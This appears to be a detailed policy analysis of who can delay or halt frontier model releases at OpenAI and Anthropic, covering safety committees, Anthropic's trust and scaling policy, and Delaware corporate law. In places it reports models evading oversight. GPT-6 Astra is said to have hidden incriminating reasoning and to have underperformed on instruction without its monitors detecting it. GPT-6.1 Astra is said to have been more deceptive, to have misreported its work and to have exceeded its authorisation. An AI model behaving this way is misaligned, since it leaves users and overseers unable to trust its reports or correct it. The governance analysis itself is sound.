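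OpenAI was following the Preparedness Framework when it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August because the model might be rated Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The article does not mention the committee, and OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

Whoever made the decision accepted a large burden on OpenAI's work. OpenAI paused its largest training run until 28 August. It also began checking the internal activity of its most capable models at every token (a small piece of text) so that it could raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin reports that this takes about 20% more computing power. Managers control the computing budget, so they must have been involved, but the committee could have asked them to act.

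The framework was out of date by then. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year and update it before any model reached a Critical level. In August 2026 OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version. Not For Private Gain points out that this version does not mention the new corporate structure or the committee's power to require safeguards. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework, but had not done so when it confirmed Astra's Critical rating two weeks later.

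Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards instead of preparing them in advance. Nobody can write perfect rules for a capability no model has yet shown, and OpenAI did tighten security before the release. But in 2025 the company had set out to prepare safeguards early so that it would not have to choose them with a finished model waiting to launch. A committee checking whether the framework was current would have had plenty of time to ask for the update.

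Accounts conflict over who was left to do the framework's tests. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. This matters because the committee relies on the company's staff to tell it how dangerous a model is.

### Who approved Astra's release?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a mixed safety record. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra respected security boundaries better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also extended its misbehaviour monitoring to all customer tasks in which the model uses tools.

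But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and OpenAI checks that text for signs of trouble. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to deliberately do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

The committee's directors are supposed to judge this kind of choice. A model that behaves better in tests may be safer to release, but those tests are less reliable if the model can hide what it is doing. OpenAI answered that its evidence of evasion came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that it was still investigating.

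OpenAI did not say who approved the release, a decision the chief executive or a delegate normally makes. If TechCrunch is right that the committee has the final say, it must at least have allowed the launch. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "safety has to become our top priority" at this level of capability, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for his view.

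### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three and a half weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to use in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In tests, the model was more deceptive than Astra and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

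Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, and the company confirmed it to Reuters. Jain said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. Neither Jain nor the company said who made the decision or whether the committee took part.

The cancellation is the clearest known case of OpenAI giving up a planned release because of safety tests. It came shortly before the company's developer conference, when a new flagship model would have been especially useful. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that lies about its work. The company kept launching other models, and by late October it had published a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra, from the same generation.

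GPT-6.1 Astra should not count as a third formal delay by the committee, because managers may have stopped it themselves without the committee needing to act. That would still be a good outcome. The prospect of a review might have made managers stricter, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it did.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In 2023, OpenAI's directors deadlocked over whether to add AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, to the board. Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release and less than three weeks before news of the GPT-6.1 cancellation. There is no public evidence that he influenced the cancellation.

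Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in that role he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He and Kolter are the two committee members who can observe the company's board. As observers, they have no vote and owe no duty to the company's shareholders.

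In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He said these numbers expressed his beliefs and were not the output of a model. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that by joining the board he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices.

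Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee has done badly by that standard so far, because outsiders can verify almost nothing it has done.

Christiano's appointment appears to fulfil OpenAI's promise of a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that it did, though "just barely", since it came about six weeks before the deadline. But California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the committee's chair, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the condition as at least two directors who are not on the company's board. OpenAI meets that version, and its critics have not objected to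 Christiano for being new.

### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026 the committee received *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. They wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They also addressed the letter to the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council.

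Their work was closely related to the committee's. Tomek Korbak had studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor and was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

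The three denied leaking to the press. Korbak and Balesni said their contacts with outside groups were part of their jobs and followed the rules at the time. Balesni added that board members and senior executives had known about the work on readable reasoning. Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes.

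This is their side of a dispute about their own dismissal, and the letter alone can't settle it. The committee has reason to look into it whoever is right. Under the 2024 reform, it is supposed to have regular contact with OpenAI's safety staff. If those staff think they could be fired for a conversation that was normal a month earlier, they will tell the committee less, and it will depend more on their managers.

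They asked OpenAI to keep its promise of giving outside safety experts employee-like access, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. They were especially worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company. If the assessors can take their findings directly to the committee's members, the committee could have a source of information that OpenAI's managers do not write.

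No public reply from the committee to the letter is known.

### Can part-time directors do this job?

Critics have three main complaints about the committee, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The two boards overlap. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still on the committee, three of its five members also sit on the company's board. OpenAI has to train them every year in how their duties on the two boards differ, but the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training.

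Some directors also have business interests. The *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras at the time. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is also a large OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. An investor in a supplier gains when OpenAI grows, which is awkward for someone who votes on whether to delay its products. These interests don't show that D'Angelo has ever voted against a delay.

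The committee's shortage of staff may be a bigger problem. Its members have other jobs, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for the committee full time. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking, and had no chief executive as of that September. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety".

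Taylor was answering a question about research staff, and it makes sense for the company to run the tests, since it has the models and the experts. But Delaware's attorney general described the committee as a "critical decision maker" on safety for the whole organisation. Without employees of their own, its members can ask good questions, but they will struggle to rerun a suspicious test or read thousands of pages of agents' messages in the few weeks before a launch. If they borrow the company's staff, they are relying on people whose bosses want the release to go ahead.

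Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that it has delayed models more than once and that nobody resisted. His testimony is the best evidence against the claim that the committee exists only on paper. OpenAI responded to the complaint about independence by appointing Christiano, and the Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The delays and the appointment are improvements on 2023, when, as far as anyone has described, the outside directors had no formal process for delaying a launch. OpenAI has not yet addressed the complaint about staff, because it has not said what help the committee gets.

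Nathan Calvin of Encode told the Associated Press in 2025 that the commitments "could be a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or just "words on paper" if they didn't. He was cautiously optimistic, especially if the committee could hire staff. Less than a year later, he co-signed Not For Private Gain's report, which found no sign that the committee had hired any.

OpenAI could answer many of these questions in its first annual report on the mission. Critics have asked OpenAI to explain when the committee delayed or halted a model, how the committee heard about the Hugging Face breach and how many people support its work. The agreement does not specify what the report must cover. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine items from 7 October to 9 November, including a report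 on community safety, but no mission report. OpenAI may have published it elsewhere, but it had not come to light by early December.

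## Who at Anthropic can hold back a model?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and one other member of staff decide whether to release a model. The board does not normally vote on releases, and neither do the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's main safeguard is that these trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, choose most of its directors. OpenAI, by comparison, gave a committee direct power to halt a release.

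### Who elects the board

Anthropic's charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its stock market listing, that it must balance this purpose against other interests, as every public benefit corporation must. Its directors may put safety first, but they may also consider the revenue a delay would cost, whereas OpenAI Group's directors must disregard investors' interests when making safety decisions.

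Anthropic has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | General matters, including the other directors, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |
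| A | Investors, including the public | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

An investor who objects to a delayed launch has no realistic way to replace the directors. The trust picks most of them, and the founders have enough votes to elect the rest. The founders' control also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors.

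Impatient shareholders therefore pose little threat to a cautious board. The public has less protection against incautious managers, because the top managers are also founders. Dario Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it. The directors the trust elects could outvote them, but only if the trust keeps its seats filled, because its majority is counted across all authorised seats, including vacant ones.

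### Does the trust have a say over releases?

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. The trustees' choices have included Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

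According to Anthropic, the trust's chair is Neil Buddy Shah, who has run a global health organisation. The trustees it has appointed include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. According to the filing, the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust still looks to him like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

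That may be enough for choosing directors, which mostly requires good judgement about people. But it would put the trustees at a disadvantage if they had to decide for themselves whether a model was safe.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no general power to approve or stop a release. Trustees who opposed a launch could advise the board and management against it. If that failed, they could remove the directors they had elected and appoint others, who could then order the chief executive to wait. But the trustees couldn't tell the new directors how to vote, because under Delaware law directors owe their duties to the company, whoever elected them.

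The trust also gives the board no new legal freedom. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that a public benefit corporation's directors could fire the chief executive at a huge cost to shareholders and still win in court, as long as they had used a reasonable process to consider the shareholders' interests. But the trust does change who the directors are, and directors who don't owe their seats to investors or founders may be more willing to use the freedom they have.

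### Who can change the trust?

Anthropic has always called the trust an experiment. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explained that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. It did not give the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

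A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was more reassuring. On its reading of the pre-listing charter, the trust's special shares would last until the trust chose to convert them, and until then Anthropic could not take away the power they gave the trust. The company also had to give the trust five days to intervene before a sale or transfer of shares carrying half the total votes.

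Both posts could be right, because a charter can fully protect the shares and still leave someone else able to change the rules for the trustees who hold them.

The listing changed who can hold back a model. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough founders have left. The employees' Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters, are presumably part of this arrangement.

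Outside investors may be unable to remove the trust just because it costs them money, which protects it. But the trust is weakest when the founders and staff agree. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back. If Anthropic's trustees replaced several directors to stop a launch that Dario Amodei wanted, its employees might be able to respond by voting. Many of them joined because they care about safety, so they might side with the trust, but they also tend to own shares in the newly listed company, and the share price depends on its next model.

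### How a release gets approved

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has been at version 3.4 since July 2026. Under it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead with a model, using a Risk Report by in-house experts. The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree. The officer also interprets the policy, checks major contracts against it and receives reports of violations.

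The board and the trust normally hear of the decision "promptly" afterwards. The directors can overrule the chief executive, as any board can, but the policy does not require managers to wait for them.

As an exception, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report when a decision relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other developers' models already pose.

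If a new Claude model could help a well-funded team design a novel pathogen, managers can decide alone whether to release it as long as they argue that their filters would stop the team. The trust gets a veto if they admit that the filters might fail but point out that a competitor already sells a similar model. This veto is the trust's strongest formal power over a model, and it applies when a company would be especially tempted to fool itself. However, managers write the argument, so they have a lot of influence over whether the trust gets a veto. The policy counters this by requiring them to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms.

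The timing of Risk Reports weakens the veto further. They appear only every few months and cover models that are already public. If Anthropic launches a significantly more capable model between reports, the policy does not require the board or the trust to approve the separate analysis of that model's risks, so their vote could come after the launch.

The reports are also difficult to judge. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and another model, which it calls Model 2. It claims that severe, hidden misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) is "very unlikely", and that if such misalignment did exist, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A trustee would have to decide whether those two estimates together describe an acceptable risk. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which is of doubtful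 value as a second opinion because the assessment concerns whether Claude can be trusted.

Outside reviewers could help more. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. They get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments are useful for the next decision but probably come too late for the current one. Anthropic has said it may later require the review to finish before the board and the trust consider the report.

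Anthropic must conduct a review if the trust requests one. Otherwise, an external review is required only when the company has significantly redacted a report on a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies only if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls this "a very high bar".

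Staff can report breaches anonymously. The board hears about these reports every quarter, and promptly if Anthropic confirms one that involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. The policy does not require anyone to pass these reports to the trust, although the trust gets regular briefings on model training, test results and safeguards. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports, so managers would find it hard to give the board a misleading one unnoticed.

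### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The first version of the policy, from 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. In version 2.2, in force from May 2025, Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

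Anthropic had already loosened the details of its policy. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round three days late and explains that the shorter interval led to rushed work. It also dropped the idea of having the board approve the tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves the company's security had to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need that level of security. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of customers was the greater danger. That may be correct, but a rule does little to constrain a launch if the company can change it a week beforehand.

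Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 24 February, saying it would keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard if other companies do not.

The company's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

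Anthropic replaced the old promise with some conditional ones. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them.

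These conditions are hard to test because Anthropic judges its own lead and admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. The old promise was most valuable in a close race, when stopping would be expensive, and the new promises mostly do not apply then. Under the old policy, directors could ask whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the matching safeguards were in place. Now they can check that managers followed the procedure, but they have to judge for themselves whether the risk is worth taking.

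Still, Anthropic's argument has some merit. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, and the new policy makes the decision to proceed harder to hide. If Anthropic goes ahead because its competitors are reckless, it has to describe the competition, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public. GovAI points out that the company can now say it finds the industry's risks unacceptable even as it proceeds. Whether that is an improvement depends on how others respond.

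Since April the policy has also included a reminder that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even when none of the policy's conditions applies, and later that year Anthropic did strongly consider it.

### Three kinds of restraint in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, only to selected organisations. By November, it had launched two versions of a single underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards and is available only to cybersecurity and biomedical organisations that apply for access.

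It is unclear whether managers set these limits alone. The policy would have let them, since it does not require a board vote on which customers get a model.

The second step came in an essay Amodei published on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, and in particular so that it could improve its filters against misuse. A pause on general release does not obviously prevent Anthropic from using a new model internally or giving it to selected customers.

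Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says "We recently decided" without mentioning the board or the trust.

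The policy did not require board approval for a delay of this kind, so management could have decided on it without a vote. Directors might have suggested it, or a trustee might have pressed for it in a briefing. It is equally unclear who prompted the pause on general release. For all three steps, the public evidence shows what Anthropic's management was willing to do, but very little about what the company's board or trust could force it to do.

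Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind that figure slightly underestimates the effect. The two assessments measure different effects of the delay. Anthropic may give up several weeks of sales of its next model while its researchers keep working, so the delay can be expensive for the company without slowing AI much.

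As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland thinks this promise could matter more, though it sounds smaller. He estimates that keeping it through a period of very fast progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as his company's.

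The new steps were not part of the Responsible Scaling Policy by early December. Anthropic's page about the policy, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current (Anthropic, 2026). Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise them over time. Until then, managers can end the steps without asking the board to change the policy.

Even a formal change might not legally bind the company. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and addresses the requirements of California's SB 53 in separate documents, so breaking a promise in the policy is not automatically a violation the state could punish.

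### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record. The offering raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). In its filing, Anthropic warned buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

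A warning like that helps protect the company, because shareholders who lose money when Anthropic holds back a dangerous model will find it hard to argue that they didn't know the model might be dangerous. The description of the board's duty to balance interests also helps, because investors can learn from it that profit is only one of three things the directors must consider.

The filing doesn't specify how much weight profit will get. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) concluded that it left the company "wiggle room" on its commitment to put humanity first. Mowshowitz noticed that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also read the filing as ruling out unilateral steps to slow down, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Five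 weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else.

That may have surprised some investors. Amodei did not give the date of the decision, but training should have started in November, the month of the listing. If managers decided on the delay before they sold the shares, and the delay mattered to the company's value, a shareholder could ask whether the prospectus should have mentioned it.

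Since the listing, anyone with $2 million worth of shares, about 24,000 at the offer price, can sue over how the directors balance the mission and profit. A hedge fund could sue over delays, or a foundation over haste, but either would probably lose under Delaware's lenient standard.

The directors will also face less obvious financial pressure. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed and had commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. It can easily afford a six-week delay, but it can't afford to stop selling better models for long, because it has promised to spend about six times the cash it had. A board that wanted to preserve its ability to pause would have to review those contracts before managers signed them, as well as reviewing the models.

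David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that a company in this position can restrain itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". The November delay is some evidence for Amodei's claim, because it came right after the listing, when bad news for the share price was especially unwelcome. But Anthropic chose the delay itself and knew that it could bear the consequences.

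### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before the shares began trading, a group of public figures issued a statement condemning Anthropic as "not a safe AI company". The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

Critics mainly charge that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group chaired by Max Tegmark, published leading figures' condemnation of this race on its website, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article that also draws on the Financial Times.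 The article also reports that Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy just before its stock market listing. If that part was the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic would need an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report on the models concerned.

The filing supports the critics on one important point. Mowshowitz describes self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and writes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Telling investors this makes it difficult for Anthropic to persuade the public that it is in no hurry.

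Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers much of the charge, whether or not he meant it as a reply. He says Anthropic's strategy is to adopt responsible practices that competitors then have to copy, for example because job candidates ask for them. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He considers it dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successors without human involvement, and wants the law to prevent it. He still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first.

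His answer depends on competitors copying the restraint. The signers could fairly reply that Anthropic's models have improved much faster than its promises. The statement does not point to a broken law, so it is not the kind of red flag that leads to liability for the directors. But they cannot plausibly say nobody told them the company's strategy might be dangerous.

### A trust or a committee?

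Suppose managers plan to launch a model on Thursday, and on Monday a researcher finds that it can help design a pathogen. A committee with the power to halt releases could meet on Tuesday and order a delay, without having to dismiss anyone or show that the whole company is badly run. Anthropic's board could also order a delay if it found out in time, but the trust could only urge managers and directors to act, or start replacing directors. Few trustees would change the leadership of one of the world's most valuable companies over a single test result.

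Suppose that no single launch is alarming, but over two years the chief executive cuts the safety staff, signs contracts that only constant growth can pay for, and relaxes the framework a little before each model so that every model passes its review. A committee that can only halt releases would have to keep blocking models that met the rules. A trust can elect directors who will change the rules or replace the chief executive. It also has power over training, internal use and spending, which a committee might hear about only when a finished model was submitted for approval.

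The trustees are also more financially independent than OpenAI's committee members, most of whom appear to sit on the board of the company whose releases they review. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company, and its directors cannot dissolve the trust the way an ordinary board can dissolve a committee.

OpenAI has promised two attorneys general that its committee will keep the power to halt a release, and its Foundation can also replace the company's directors. Anthropic has never been a charity, so it did not need a state's permission to restructure and made no such promise. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic's founders and employees could overrule the trust without asking anyone outside the company.

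## How should a board and its managers divide a release decision?

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive normally decides whether to release a model. Delaware law allows this, but it would also allow the board to vote on every launch, or to vote on some and leave the rest to managers.

### What a board can hand over

Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors may run it themselves or direct the officers who do. The board can define officers' duties in a resolution. For example, it could authorise the chief executive to launch any model below a certain level of risk and reserve decisions on all other models for itself, or attach conditions to the chief executive's authority, such as a completed security test.

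Alternatively, the board can delegate release decisions to a committee of one or more directors. Section 141(c) lets a committee use almost all of the board's authority, and the exceptions, such as changing the bylaws, don't cover releases. A small committee can meet by phone at short notice. But unless the company sets a stricter rule, a majority of the members is a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so if only three members of a five-person committee attend, two of them can approve a release. A board that wants more people to examine a dangerous model should raise the quorum.

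A board can take these powers back with another resolution, so a promise that must hold even if the board changes its mind needs a firmer basis. A contract is one option, but its limits are unclear. In January 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the ruling against Moelis's contract with its founder because the lawsuit came too late. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that the court expressly declined to decide whether the contract violated section 141(a). The 2024 amendment that protects such contracts covers only those with shareholders. A developer that wanted to give an outside safety institute a veto over launches would do better to put the veto in its charter, because section 141(a) lets a charter assign the board's powers to someone else.

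### What officers must tell the board

A board that leaves release decisions to its officers depends on them to report problems. In January 2023 a Delaware court held for the first time that officers have their own duty of oversight.

*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) concerned David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that he had sexually harassed employees and ignored signs of widespread harassment at the company, including a walkout in 30 cities. Fairhurst argued that only directors have a duty of oversight. Laster rejected this argument because officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. Officers also work at the company full time, so they are more likely to see trouble first.

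Officers are also the board's agents, so they must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that matter to their work or that they have reason to know the board would want. A board can widen this duty by telling officers what it wants to know. OpenAI's directors had apparently not done this before ChatGPT's launch.

How much an officer must oversee depends on the job. O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) explains that the chief executive and the chief compliance officer have company-wide duties, while other officers are mostly responsible for their own departments. But some warnings are so serious that any officer must report them. For example, a finance chief who learned that engineers had skipped a legally required test would have to report it, even though testing is outside the finance department.

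Laster drew on a 2005 federal case about the airline Tower Air, whose safety director had warned officers about maintenance problems. The officers allegedly did nothing, and the appeals court let the claim against them proceed because "lives are on the line". The court was less sure about officers who had merely failed to tell the board, which gives boards another reason to put reporting duties in writing.

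As with directors, an officer is liable for poor oversight only if shareholders prove bad faith. The shareholders must also ask the board to sue the officer, or show that asking would be futile. On 1 March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors. According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors*, the shareholders had criticised the directors' response to the warnings without showing that it was in bad faith. Laster (2023) explained in *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* that the claim against Fairhurst then failed too, because the shareholders had not asked the board to sue him and, with the directors no longer facing liability, could not show that asking would have been futile. In practice, a board usually has to enforce its officers' duties itself, by suing them or, more often, by firing them.

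### When directors can rely on experts

Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. The section names only directors and committee members, so it does not clearly protect a chief executive who approves a launch as an officer.

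In Brehm v. Eisner (2000), a case about a large severance payment at Disney, Delaware's Supreme Court said that directors lose this protection if, for example, they did not actually rely on the expert or they missed an issue so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised.

Suppose a biology lab reports that a new model cannot help anyone design a virus. Directors may rely on the report when they judge that risk, but it is not evidence about cyberattacks, which the lab did not test and may not understand. They could not rely on it in good faith if they knew managers had given the lab a weaker version of the model.

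### Four ways to divide the decision

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Arrangement | What the board does | Time it adds | What directors must judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice only | Hears about each release shortly before or after it | Almost none | Whether the notice describes a serious problem |
| Review with power to delay | Sees the evidence; the launch goes ahead unless the board objects | A few days, mostly while managers answer questions | Whether the evidence is complete and believable |
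| Prior approval above a risk threshold | Votes before a dangerous model can launch | One to three weeks for those models, none for others | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Policy approval | Approves the safety framework, which managers then apply | None at launch, weeks when the framework changes | Which safeguards future models will need |

Notifying the board is enough for a minor update. For a dangerous model, notice usually comes too late, and managers choose the wording, so they can describe a failed test as "an area for further work". Anthropic's board normally hears of a release decision promptly after managers have made it.

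Under a review with power to delay, the release goes ahead unless the board objects before the deadline. This arrangement fails when busy directors let the deadline pass, or when nobody wants to be the one to object after the company has booked the launch event. The board can lower that risk by refusing to start the review period until managers have delivered every document.

Requiring board approval before a release forces directors to make up their minds. The weakness is that managers normally decide whether a model meets the threshold for approval, and they have a reason to find that it falls just below. A board should require its approval in doubtful cases, such as GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, as well as in clear ones. It should also review its own record, because a committee that has approved 20 launches in a row without conditions may no longer be examining them closely.

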